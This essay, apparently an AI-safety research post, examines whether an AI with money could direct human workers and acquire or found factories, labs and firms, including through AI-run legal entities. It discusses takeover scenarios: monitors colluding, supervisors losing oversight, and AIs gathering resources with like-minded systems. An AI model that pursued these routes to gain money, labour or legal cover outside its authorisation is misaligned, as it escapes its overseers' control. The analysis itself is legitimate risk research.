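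The AI may also be a poor judge of its own instructions. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of the same AI may make correlated errors. If one copy writes a wrong instruction and another checks the video, the second may approve the result because it shares the misunderstanding. The independent mistakes in Kremer's model tend to spread faults thinly across all the products, whereas a shared mistake would spoil a whole batch and leave others untouched. Losing a whole batch isn't always worse than having scattered faults, but a copy that shares the first one's misunderstandings won't catch as many as 90% of its errors.

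### What warehouses and delivery apps add

Software already directs a lot of physical work. A delivery app offers a courier an order, tracks the courier's phone, and lets the customer report food that never arrives. Warehouses control work more closely. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres, cites earlier research showing that warehouses judge performance mainly by preset productivity metrics.

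Couriers do something close to piecework, but deliveries, like collected parcels, are single tasks that don't depend on one another. Warehouse workers depend on each other more, but they work inside a firm, in a building the firm designed so that scanning an item records what happened to it. Their experience is therefore evidence that software can do part of the managing within a firm, but much weaker evidence that it could manage the work without one.

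How well monitoring works also depends on the worker. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* draws on research by Briken and Taylor, who studied warehouses in areas where jobs were scarce and found that this technology was particularly effective at monitoring people with little experience of stable employment and few other options. A skilled toolmaker with other job offers can leave rather than accept such monitoring. Productivity metrics also suit work where the employer mainly wants speed, whereas a machinist who hurries may well do more harm than good.

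### When management costs almost nothing

A defender of piecework could reply that Coase and Williamson were describing the costs of human managers, and that an AI manager is cheap and doesn't tire. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. An agent could request many quotes at once and keep following up for weeks. For a physical job such as fixing a sink, it could diagnose the problem, find the parts, choose a tradesperson and book the visit. Without considering superintelligent AI, they expect the cost of using an intermediary to fall even where a skilled human does the work.

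Mehta and Deshkumar argue that a marketplace with a programming interface and an escrow system, which holds the payment until the job is done, already makes it much easier to recruit people for physical tasks. But easier communication can also hinder hiring. Shahidi and colleagues warn that AI-written job applications may flood employers and make good candidates harder to pick out.

Other recent work on AI agents mostly expects firms to change but survive. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that cheaper market transactions may shrink firms, but unevenly, because highly specific investments still favour keeping work in-house. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis in California Management Review that reaches a similar view and warns of an "Illusion of Efficiency" when many agents fail to coordinate. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) lists problems that automation leaves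 or creates, including model error, gaps in auditing and risks where software controls physical equipment. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that somebody has to be accountable for the result, which becomes awkward when a dozen unconnected people have contributed to it. All of this is theory, much of it about office work or software, and none of it measures what happens when an AI buys factory work by the piece.

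Even if the AI's own planning were free, it would still have to pay for each new worker's preparation time. Suppose a job at the lathe takes ten minutes, and a newcomer first needs twenty minutes to get to the shop, read the instructions and find the tools. Two-thirds of the time the AI pays for is then preparation. A worker who stays all day prepares only once, and over a year would also learn which instructions can be ignored.

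If AI lowers the cost of management, firms would benefit as well as markets. Coase thought firms stop growing because organising costs and managers' mistakes rise as the work becomes more spread out and more varied. Hadfield and Koh suggest that such limits come from human nature, since people communicate slowly and mostly dislike work. AI systems can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to train them not to shirk. This applies only to the AI managers, since the machinists they hire are still human. But an AI that could follow every job in a plant at once might need far fewer layers of management than a human employer. Williamson insists that a cost matters to the choice between market and firm only if it differs between them. If AI makes both cheaper, piecework gains no general advantage, and the firm probably remains the better arrangement where the steps depend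 closely on one another.

An AI that relies on piecework, buying closely connected steps one at a time from strangers, will waste much of what it makes or spend heavily on checking if faults are hard to see from a distance or impossible to repair. Firms already get around this problem by keeping the same people together under one plan, and an AI with money could try to employ people in the same way or buy a firm that already does. The argument therefore does not by itself show that human proxies suit only small tasks.

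## Can an AI guide ordinary workers through skilled physical work?

An AI that employs people directly, instead of buying their work by the piece, still has to find people who can do the job. Experienced machinists probably already have employers. The AI might instead hire twenty people who have never used a lathe and tell them what to do. If that worked, it could recruit almost any able-bodied adult who wanted the wage. Otherwise, it would have to compete for skilled staff with every other employer in the trade.

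### Cameras and earpieces

In AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work while an AI plans it, instructs them and checks the result. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, describes how this could work. Workers would wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would follow their actions and give each of them specific advice in real time. It would use the recordings to find more efficient ways to run whole factories. On complicated projects, it would also track many people at once and adjust the plan as they worked.

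In the machine shop, a newcomer at the lathe would wear a head camera and an earpiece. The AI would tell her which bar to pick up, how to clamp it and which tool to fit, and it would stop her if the bar sat crooked. If the first part came out too wide, the AI would work out why and tell her what to change. Meanwhile, it would ask the person at the saw to slow down because the lathe had fallen behind.

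Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to arrive before fully automated factories because it requires progress only in what AI can do on computers. They think it could in principle spread quite quickly, though the pace would depend on regulation and people's ability to adapt. They make a rough guess that it could raise physical output about tenfold, assuming, among other things, that AI direction would bring most workers close to the level of the best.

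*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, discusses a starker version. Ajeya Cotra, whose report Karnofsky used for his estimates, imagines a thousand people replacing specialised chip workers and doing the unskilled physical work that a population of AIs still needs. They would wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects robots to take much longer than Cotra does, thinks a thousand is far too few but accepts the basic idea. He says an AI could run a whole society by telling people exactly what to do if they were willing, though he doubts that anyone would put up with it. He thinks this might become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

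### Telling and practising

Some of a machinist's skill can be explained in words. An AI could supply facts, such as which tool suits which steel, and give the steps in the right order. It could also diagnose a fault if the worker filmed the symptoms or read out a gauge. Touch, timing and speed come only with practice. A worker told to tighten a fitting until it is snug may still strip the thread because she hasn't learned what snug feels like.

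People use "tacit knowledge" to mean both unwritten facts and bodily skill, which causes some confusion. A machinist may never have written down that one of the lathes drifts on cold mornings, but he can tell anyone who asks. He can't pass on his feel for fitting parts by answering questions.

Critics of AI-directed labour object that detailed instructions can't make a person good at a physical task, because the worker needs muscle memory, which takes repetition. An AI that kept improving its factories would, they argue, keep changing the movements before anyone had mastered them.

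An AI can coach a welder by voice before and after a weld, but speech is too slow to guide her hand during it. According to *WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026), a beginner practising a common type of welding should move the torch at 15 to 25 inches per minute and keep its tip 6 to 15 millimetres from the metal. At 20 inches per minute, the torch moves about 8.5 millimetres every second. If an AI takes two seconds to say "slower, and closer", the torch will have moved about 17 millimetres by the time it finishes, and the advice may no longer be right even if the welder reacts instantly.

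Xu and colleagues tried a faster way to guide workers, building a headset into a welding helmet and attaching a motion tracker to the torch. The display turned red whenever the welder's speed, distance or torch angles left the target range. Twenty-four complete novices trained with both the headset and instructional videos, half starting with each. Each method took about 25 minutes and ended with a test of six unassisted welds. On the first test, those who had trained with the headset did better than those who had watched videos (p = 0.032), mainly because they held a steadier speed and a better angle. They kept their advantage after switching to the videos.

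So live guidance can help people learn a physical skill faster, and they can retain what they learn for at least a few minutes after the guidance stops. Many participants reported relying less on the display over time and more on the sound of the weld or the vibration of the torch, which suggests that they were acquiring the feel for the work that critics think instructions can't convey. They still had to practise, making dozens of welds in a single session.

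The study tested participants straight after training and compared the headset with videos, not with a human instructor. It scored how they moved the torch but not how strong the weld was. Participants didn't get better at controlling the torch's distance from the metal, which the researchers attribute largely to the headset's poor picture and limited depth perception. One participant said the display showed that an angle was wrong but not how to hold the torch to correct it. The feedback came from sensors with fixed targets, so the result is weak evidence about language models. It still weakens the muscle-memory objection for work in which the movements stay the same long enough to practise. An AI that changed the movements every week would lose much of the benefit, but it could choose to change them less often.

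### A chip industry without its people

Lee's own objection concerns unwritten facts more than muscle memory. He asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the chip plants if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could quite possibly take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. He believes similar situations exist throughout the economy. If textbooks would not be enough for billions of intelligent people, they might not be enough for an AI that hired some of those people and guided them through earpieces.

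Cotra gives two replies. The first is that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese worker's job would be profitable. They would have used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The second is that AI systems may become very good at learning unfamiliar tasks. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

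Lee is not sure the profits would be so large. He suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that the remaining staff are there partly because someone who knows the machines has to come in at night when they break down. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Lee agrees that people will try to do this. Her argument is more convincing for the chip plants than for their suppliers. Clara Collier, who interviewed them both, pointed out that companies may have less incentive to train AI on the many obscure steps further up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those steps, but an AI that has to hire people because robots are scarce could not rely on that.

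How much trial and error would help depends on how long each trial takes. Suppose that a batch of chips takes ten weeks to pass through a plant and a certain fault shows up only at the end. No matter how clever the AI is, it can change something and see the result only about five times a year. It could learn faster by testing many changes side by side and measuring the chips at intermediate stages, but it would still have to wait ten weeks to see whether a change had fixed the fault.

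The thought experiment also removes the experts, but while they are alive and willing to work, an AI with money could pay them to run the machines, wear cameras and explain what they are doing. Lee's argument therefore applies most strongly to an AI that wants to do without humans or has made enemies of the ones it needs. If the AI is still hiring people, the argument implies only that some of them must be experts.

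### Novices in a cleanroom

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Harvard experiment that tested something close to this. The user works in a cleanroom, a laboratory with very little dust where people make microscopic devices using many of the same processes as chip plants. She wears mixed-reality goggles that film what she sees and overlay instructions on her view. Several language models split the work of describing the scene, identifying which step she has reached, comparing it with the written procedure, and then warning her of a mistake or showing her what to do next.

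The system learned the work from more than textbooks. Lin and colleagues first recorded experts doing it, sometimes with their hand and eye movements, and matched the recordings to each step. The system also used facts about that cleanroom, including the measured light output of one of its machines. Like the machine settings in Lee's example, this is knowledge a computer could store once someone had measured it.

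Novices with only a manual often failed to complete plasma etching, which removes material from a wafer, or did the steps in the wrong order. Novices with the goggles were as productive as a typical experienced user. When spreading a liquid into a thin film on a spinning wafer, the guided novices got the thickness into the target range on their first attempt, while the unguided ones produced broken films or missed the range by a long way. The system also recognised and helped correct an average of 96% of errors across four kinds of etching error that the researchers had picked in advance. These included wrong settings, such as 100 watts for 10 seconds instead of 50 watts for 30 seconds.

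The same project slightly supports Cotra's second reply. The system helped researchers find the right settings for a film in two measurements instead of the twelve that an exhaustive search would have required.

These results are encouraging for the proposal, though some of the researchers work for UltraReality Technology, which has a commercial interest in such goggles. A manual is also a weak baseline, since newcomers to a cleanroom normally learn from a colleague. The tasks were particularly well suited to guidance. In plasma etching, the person loads the wafer, enters numbers and waits for the right pressure, while the machine does the precise work. Novices mostly fail by forgetting a step or entering the wrong value, and instructions can prevent both mistakes. None of the tests required a novice to repair the etching machine.

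### The trial with 153 novices

The most careful test of AI help for novices gave a less encouraging result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and attempted five tasks. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but no human teacher. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from.

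The trial's main measure was whether people completed a core sequence of three of the tasks. Four people with AI help did (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), so the trial found no sign of a benefit on this measure. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, a true doubling of the odds would have produced a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time.

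Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes no effect and even some harm, but it makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's plain-language summary, concludes that there was probably no large effect, though AI may have helped modestly with individual tasks.

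The results on individual tasks don't quite fit the explanation that AI guidance fails because the work depends on tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor and by learning to recognise healthy cells by sight. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, as did 69% of the AI group (p = 0.059). The AI group struggled more with a task that depended on analysis and on choosing the right materials, where the models often gave wrong answers. Better models could correct these mistakes of knowledge without the novices needing more manual skill.

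The trial also tested a different arrangement from the one that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Participants decided when to ask for help and what to ask about. They could upload photographs, but 40% of them never did. No AI watched them work or interrupted when something was going wrong. An AI with a camera might notice a mistake that a novice misses and so wouldn't ask about, but the camera wouldn't help if the AI then gave her the wrong advice.

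Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some laboratory skills better than text, and mention augmented reality as a possible improvement. An AI can't yet reliably make its own demonstrations. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight leading video-generation models on laboratory instructions and found that the scenes and objects often looked right while the required actions were missing, unclear or out of order. For now an AI would do better to find a human's video or pay an expert to film one.

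No public hands-on trial with 2026 models seems to have followed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory result with a study of tasks done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The benefit seems much smaller in hands-on work than in computer tasks, although the studies differed in other ways too.

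The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives a more hopeful account. In the institute's internal studies, novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute did not publish the numbers with this claim, and heavier users may have been more motivated. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in cell culture and didn't find it. In the institute's other tests, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on written questions about failed experiments. A novice can therefore get good advice about a failed experiment, but it helps only if they describe the problem correctly and can carry out the remedy.

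### Guided hands in hospitals

The clearest cases of AI guidance working for a manual skill come from medicine. To take an ultrasound image of the heart, a person has to hold a probe against the chest and make small movements to find the right position and angle. *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms* (Narang, Bae and colleagues, 2021) tested software that evaluated the image and gave instructions for improving it. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each used the software to scan 30 patients. According to Cardiovascular Business, experts judged 98.8% of the scans good enough to assess the left side of the heart and 92.5% good enough to assess the size of the right.

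A later study, *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025), reached a similar result for the lungs. Each patient had one scan by an expert and another by a health worker with AI guidance. Most of the guided workers were nurses and medical assistants who were new to ultrasound, though a few were doctors who had trained in it (Thom, *AI makes lung ultrasound acquisition easy*). The guided workers produced usable images about as often as the experts did, but those who weren't doctors took 18 minutes on average, compared with 10.8 for the doctors using the same software (AuntMinnie, *AI guidance leads to better LUS image acquisition by novice users*).

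Ultrasound depends on touch, so these results suggest that software can guide some work that does. The software could help because the image showed at once whether the probe was in the right place, and because a bad angle does no harm, so the nurse could keep adjusting until the picture was good. By contrast, a welder who drifts off course has already made a bad weld by the time the display turns red. The nurses and medical assistants were also used to handling patients, so they had more relevant experience than a newcomer to a machine shop would.

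Experience reduces the need for guidance, sometimes quickly. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 scrub nurses assembled instruments in a simulated operation, once with a headset and once with a paper manual. They worked faster with the headset and found the work less taxing. The less experienced nurses gained most, and the benefit seemed to change at around four to six previous uses. If factory assembly were similar, a newcomer might need close direction for a few days and then only when something unusual happened.

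### Repairs, interruptions and crowds

The evidence from industry is more limited. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) cites reviews which found that headsets help people learn assembly procedures. The reviews also found that firms have trouble writing the instructions, tracking the work and fitting the devices into production. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes an experiment in which people doing assembly with a robot's help chose parts by looking at them. Choosing took them 39.0 seconds instead of 47.5, but this doesn't show that they finished the whole assembly faster.

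The same survey describes emergency simulations in which remote doctors watched through a paramedic's glasses and gave instructions. Among the fifteen teams analysed, communication broke down less often with the glasses than over the radio, but calls lasted longer than by telephone. This suggests that watching someone's work can prevent misunderstandings without saving time. The remote experts were human, so this is evidence about the camera and earpiece more than about AI.

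A guide for repair work must handle events that written procedures don't cover. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) lists some of the requirements. The guide should remember where the worker was when she was interrupted, distinguish a harmless variation from a real mistake, find the right local version of the procedure, and keep its instructions from blocking her view of the work. Workers in a plant would soon learn to ignore a guide that often raised false alarms.

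None of these experiments had one AI direct dozens of workers whose tasks depended on one another. Such coordination is the part of Davidson and Hadshar's proposal that would matter most in a factory, and it remains almost untested. An AI could monitor more workers than a human foreman can, but if a newcomer at the lathe takes three times as long as planned, the worker at the next machine will still have nothing to do.

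### Where experience would still count

AI guidance seems most likely to let unskilled people do a job when a machine makes the precise movements, or when an instrument immediately shows whether the worker is moving correctly. The steps must also be slow enough for instructions to arrive in time, and mistakes must be easy to undo. Loading and setting up machines, assembling parts, taking routine measurements and replacing faulty modules often meet these conditions. Output would be slow at first, and the AI would still need a record of how an experienced worker does the job.

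Manual work that must be both fast and precise takes practice, though good feedback could shorten the training. Someone may produce a good practice weld after an hour in a headset, but that doesn't show that they can be trusted with a high-pressure pipe. Dangerous jobs also need people who can react correctly before they have heard the full instruction. Guided novices are well suited to replacing a part that the machine has already identified as broken, but not to finding an intermittent fault by a machine's sound or feel, unless sensors can pick up the same signs.

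In the twenty-person machine shop, an AI might therefore manage with a few experienced machinists and a larger number of guided newcomers. It could rely less on newcomers in a chip plant if Lee is right that the routine work there is already automated and the remaining staff mostly handle breakdowns. The people who understand those machines already have jobs, so an AI would have to hire them away or take over the plant along with its staff.

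## Could an AI with money buy or build whole firms, laboratories and factories?

Buying a plant and keeping its staff would solve most of the problems that piecework creates. The twenty-person machine shop already has a manager, experienced machinists, someone who measures the parts, and a steel supplier who gives it credit. An AI that bought the shop could ask the manager for a batch of parts by Friday without understanding in detail how the shop runs.

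Many human owners work this way. Berkshire Hathaway, the holding company built up by Warren Buffett, has had nearly 400,000 employees in the businesses it owns and fewer than thirty people at its headquarters. The headquarters staff choose managers, move money between businesses and read the accounts, but they could not run a railway, a brickmaker and a chocolate company themselves. An AI could do most of their work from a computer. This is the best reason to think that human proxies could do more for an AI than small, separate jobs.

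But Berkshire mostly lets its businesses carry on with what they did before. An absent owner who wants a brickmaker to produce something new needs people who can make the change, and must tell them enough to do it. So the comparison applies best to an AI that wants ordinary products from ordinary firms.

### Ordering, investing, buying and founding

The AI could use a factory without owning one by ordering from a contract manufacturer, which makes products to other companies' designs. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI systems, but it has no chip plant and pays TSMC to make them. TSMC carries out all the connected steps itself, and finds and deals with most of the faults. Contract laboratories offer a similar service for research. The customer specifies an experiment, and the laboratory's scientists run it and send back the data.

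An AI that orders goods from a manufacturer still leaves many decisions to people. The manufacturer decides whether to take the order, which customer to serve first and when to stop, and its engineers see the design. For some goods, the law also requires suppliers to check who the customer is and where the goods will go. The customer needs staff too. Nvidia orders its chips from other companies and still employs tens of thousands of people. An AI could do much of their design work, but somebody may still have to visit the supplier when a new product keeps failing.

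If the supplier is willing but has no spare capacity, the AI could invest in it. A machine shop with a full order book and no cash could use the money to buy more lathes. The investor gets a share of the firm and perhaps some influence over its board, but the managers still run it and have other owners to consider. Investing therefore works best when the AI wants more of something the managers already want to make. AI could have much wider influence if many investors relied on it. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other safety researchers, Christiano (2023) imagines a future in which AI systems run most investment firms. These systems could affect which factories get built across an industry without owning any of them.

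An AI that buys a firm outright can replace its managers, set its budget and choose its products. It also gets the staff, the equipment and most of the supplier contracts. However, the owners have to agree to sell, and governments review some large purchases for their effects on competition or national security. The employees can also leave, and those who know most about the machines usually find it easiest to get another job. If the best machinist resigns a month after the sale, the AI loses knowledge it paid for. Even if everyone stays, the sale doesn't increase the number of machines in the world.

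Founding a firm would give an AI the most freedom but the least to start with. It could choose a site, install cameras and gauges at every machine, and design the work for newcomers working under guidance instead of retraining an established workforce. But it would have to find suppliers, get permits, and teach strangers to work together. Andon Market is a small example, although humans signed its lease and employ its staff. For anything more specialised than a shop, the AI would also need experienced people, who mostly work for established firms that an AI might buy instead.

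An AI could combine several of these routes. It might order lathes, buy the shop that installs them, and start a new plant with some of that shop's staff.

### What 50,000 employees would cost

Suppose an AI hired 50,000 workers, as many as a major manufacturer employs. At $50,000 each per year, they would cost $2.5 billion a year. If each worker also needed $200,000 of equipment, the AI would spend a one-time $10 billion on top of that, for a first-year total of $12.5 billion.

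The $50,000 wage is too low for the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employing someone in American manufacturing cost roughly $45 an hour in 2025, including benefits. That is about $94,000 for a full-time year, or $4.7 billion for all 50,000 workers. Labour is much cheaper in many other countries, so $50,000 may still be reasonable for an AI that can hire anywhere.

The cost of equipment depends far more on the industry. In April 2024, the US Commerce Department expected TSMC to invest more than $65 billion in three plants in Arizona and create about 6,000 direct manufacturing jobs. That is nearly $11 million per job, more than fifty times the assumed $200,000, though it includes the buildings as well as the machines. Ten years of an employee's pay would be less than a tenth of that amount. Equipping 50,000 people at the same rate would cost about $540 billion.

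So $12.5 billion might equip a very large group of machine shops, but it would not pay for even one of the Arizona plants, which average about $22 billion each. A workforce of 50,000 would also be small compared with an industrial base, since American manufacturing alone employs 12 to 13 million people. Paying all of them would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, and that excludes workers at the mines, power stations and foreign suppliers they depend on.

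OpenAI and Anthropic now each take in several times $12.5 billion a year, so a workforce of this size would cost the largest AI companies less than their annual revenue. But they already spend heavily on computing power, and to pay for the workforce they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or cut other spending.

A firm that the AI bought would pay most of its own wages from its sales. If a machine shop spent a tenth of its time on parts for the AI and sold the rest of its output as before, the AI would have to cover only that tenth. Counting the shop's full wage bill would then overstate the annual cost about tenfold, although neither figure includes the purchase price. The AI's share of the costs would grow as it took more of the output. If the shop stopped serving other customers, the AI would have to cover all its costs, including materials such as steel.

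### Whose money is it?

An AI that has to earn its own money would need time to reach these totals. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, started with $100,000 and lost part of it. Turning $100,000 into $12.5 billion takes about 17 doublings. An AI that doubled its money every six months, which would be extraordinary for an investor, would need eight and a half years. If it doubled its money every month, it would need about 17 months.

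Cold Takes suggests that the AI researchers and traders in its scenario could end up with an economy at least as large as the human one. That is possible, but trading and research have different limits. Short-term trading profits come largely from other traders, so 300 million copies could not each earn as much as each of the first thousand. Research can create new wealth, but somebody has to turn a discovery into a product, which may require prototypes, trials, official approval and a sales force. An AI could raise money on the promise of a valuable invention, but investors would want to know who owned it and who would repay them if it failed.

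An AI would not need to buy a machine shop if the owner had already entrusted it with the budget and asked it to run the place. In Christiano's scenario, companies have already put AI systems in charge of designing and running warehouses, factories and data centres because the systems are good at it. He describes this world as very different from today's and does not claim to know how far away it is, but he points out that if AI's economic impact doubled every year, it would not take long to grow from billions of dollars to trillions. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about ten years.

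An AI entrusted with a company's money can spend a great deal on the company's business but much less on anything else, because the money has a purpose and people expect results. The owner of the shop wants parts that customers will pay for, and an accountant will ask why the shop bought a second furnace. Christiano expects that humans will gradually lose track of the details and that other AI systems will do most of the monitoring. One AI that misused its budget would then probably run into others that opposed it or alerted people. He worries that many systems, including those that do the monitoring, could turn against humans at the same time. He calls his conclusions speculative and puts the outcomes he describes at "tens of percent" rather than very likely.

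An AI with its own money can choose what a lathe is used for, but may take years to afford one. An AI entrusted with someone else's money may control thousands of lathes immediately but have little freedom to decide what they make. Arguments that an AI could "just hire people" often assume it would have both a company's budget and an independent owner's freedom. It would have both only if it had already grown rich, or if the people and systems supervising it had largely stopped doing so.

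### What money does not shorten

An AI with money can get the use of existing machines within weeks or months by ordering from a firm or buying one. New machines and plants take longer, and money does little to shorten some of the delays.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona was slow to open. The company announced it in May 2020, started construction in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023, it postponed production to 2025 because it had too few workers with the skills to install the equipment, and said it would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. High-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. By mid-2024, the site had about 2,200 employees, roughly half of whom had come from Taiwan.

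TSMC had plenty of money, the support of the American government and more experience of making advanced chips than anyone else, but it still could not hire enough people with the right skills locally. It moved in its own specialists to fill the gap, which a newcomer to the industry could not have done.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster. The company says that it built Colossus in 122 days in 2024, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and doubled that number in another 92 days. It used an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a new building. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, and local groups objected to the pollution. Running a data centre like this takes hundreds of staff rather than thousands.

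Colossus shows how quickly a rich and impatient owner can fill a building with equipment that other firms have already made. Crews had to connect power, cooling and network cables to many nearly identical machines, and they could work on different parts of the site at the same time. The hardest manufacturing had already taken place in chip plants that took years to build. An AI could hope to match xAI's speed when building a data centre or a simple assembly plant, but it could not reasonably expect to build a chip plant as quickly.

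Some of the delay in Arizona was avoidable. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip plants, says a plant typically takes 38 months to build in the United States and 19 months in Taiwan, where permits come faster and crews work around the clock. So good organisation can save a lot of time without new technology. An AI might save more by planning the work in finer detail, noticing clashes between trades before they reach the site, and ordering the items with the longest delivery times first, but Taiwan's 19 months already reflects decades of practice by the people who are best at this work.

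Equipment can take as long to obtain as the building takes to construct. The most advanced chip plants print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and it ships a few dozen a year. A buyer who offered twice the price might get one sooner, but another plant would then get one later. To raise the total, ASML and its suppliers, such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, would have to expand. Buyers of large electrical transformers have often had to wait two years or more for similar reasons.

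An AI with money can hire scarce specialists away from other plants by paying more, but this increases the number in the industry only if higher pay attracts newcomers and somebody trains them. Guidance through cameras and headsets might shorten that training, particularly for routine tasks. Permits depend on officials, who have to read applications and hear objections. Good paperwork helps, but statutory waiting periods are the same for every applicant.

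An AI can avoid most of these waits if it needs only a modest share of what industry already produces, but not if it wants a larger or different industrial base, because it would then have to build things that nobody sells yet.

### Who signs, and who answers for it?

Whether the AI buys or builds, sellers and contractors will want a party they can hold to the contract. This is usually a company, which can own a factory, employ people, sue and be sued because the law treats it as a person for many purposes. But under most company law, a company is also expected to have humans in some roles.

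The Delaware Code puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board, whose members must all be natural persons, meaning humans. Delaware was the legal home of 68% of Fortune 500 companies in 2022, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Britain's *Companies Act 2006* allows one company to be a director of another, but at least one director must be a natural person. An AI could therefore advise the board or run the business from day to day, while the directors remained legally responsible even if they did not understand what it was doing.

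Some American companies may not need any humans in charge. A limited liability company (LLC) runs largely on a private operating agreement. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that such an agreement can give legal effect to the output of software. In his view, LLC law already permits a company with no human members, through which a software system could in practice own property and make contracts.

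Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had gone, because this would go against the structure and purpose of the statutes even if their wording allowed it. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, was more alarmed, writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of Bayern's argument.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, replied that the alarm is a reason to change the law and does not show that he has misread it. Lawyers once thought single-owner companies were an abuse too, and they are now routine. Bayern also doubts that courts could draw a sensible line. In a shorter post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, if at all. Because American states generally leave a company's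 internal affairs to the law of its home state, he thinks one permissive state would be enough.

Bayern's comparison is good, but it does not fully answer Scherer. Courts sometimes have to draw awkward lines, and a judge might care a great deal whether anyone could be held accountable. Bayern accepts that a company without members would still face ordinary regulation and that a state could sue to dissolve it. Such a company would also have to hire a lawyer when sued, or it could lose by default.

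Delaware may soon let AI agents run companies openly. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes a proposed "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, which an AI agent would manage. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An AIC could own property, take on debts and go to court in its own name. It would have a single member, either a person or another company, who must give it enough capital. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if they failed to do that, or used the company for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law.

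At first, AICs would operate only in a supervised trial. A committee including the Attorney General and the state's chief justice would decide which to admit, and officials could suspend them. Each AIC would have to keep a log and tell anyone it dealt with that it was a test entity, and it could not go into banking. Fasken adds that the AI would need built-in limits on its activities and would have to check each proposed action against them. The legislature is due to take up the bill in January 2027.

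Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses run by AI are coming anyway, and that without a legal home they will move offshore, out of reach of the courts. Critics doubt that these are the only options. The law professor David Hoffman called the plan "a solution in search of a problem", according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Another law professor, Christopher Bruner, saw no overarching plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. In October James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents from Delaware. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* quotes his concern that AICs could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility.

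Fasken explains the problem behind these complaints. Much of a company's liability depends on what its people knew and intended, and the fear of losing a job or going to prison deters people but may not deter software. The draft bill would presume certain things about the AI's knowledge and intentions, but nobody knows how well that would work. If an AI-run factory did more damage than its capital could cover, the victims or the taxpayer might have to bear the rest.

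Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose a different arrangement, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own, tying an AI's actions to a human owner. They also expect the AIs running an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because the company would own the computing power and other resources they need. This would make the company more consistent, and so more responsive to the threat of being sued. It is less reassuring about takeover risk, since it would reward AIs for gathering resources together with like-minded systems.

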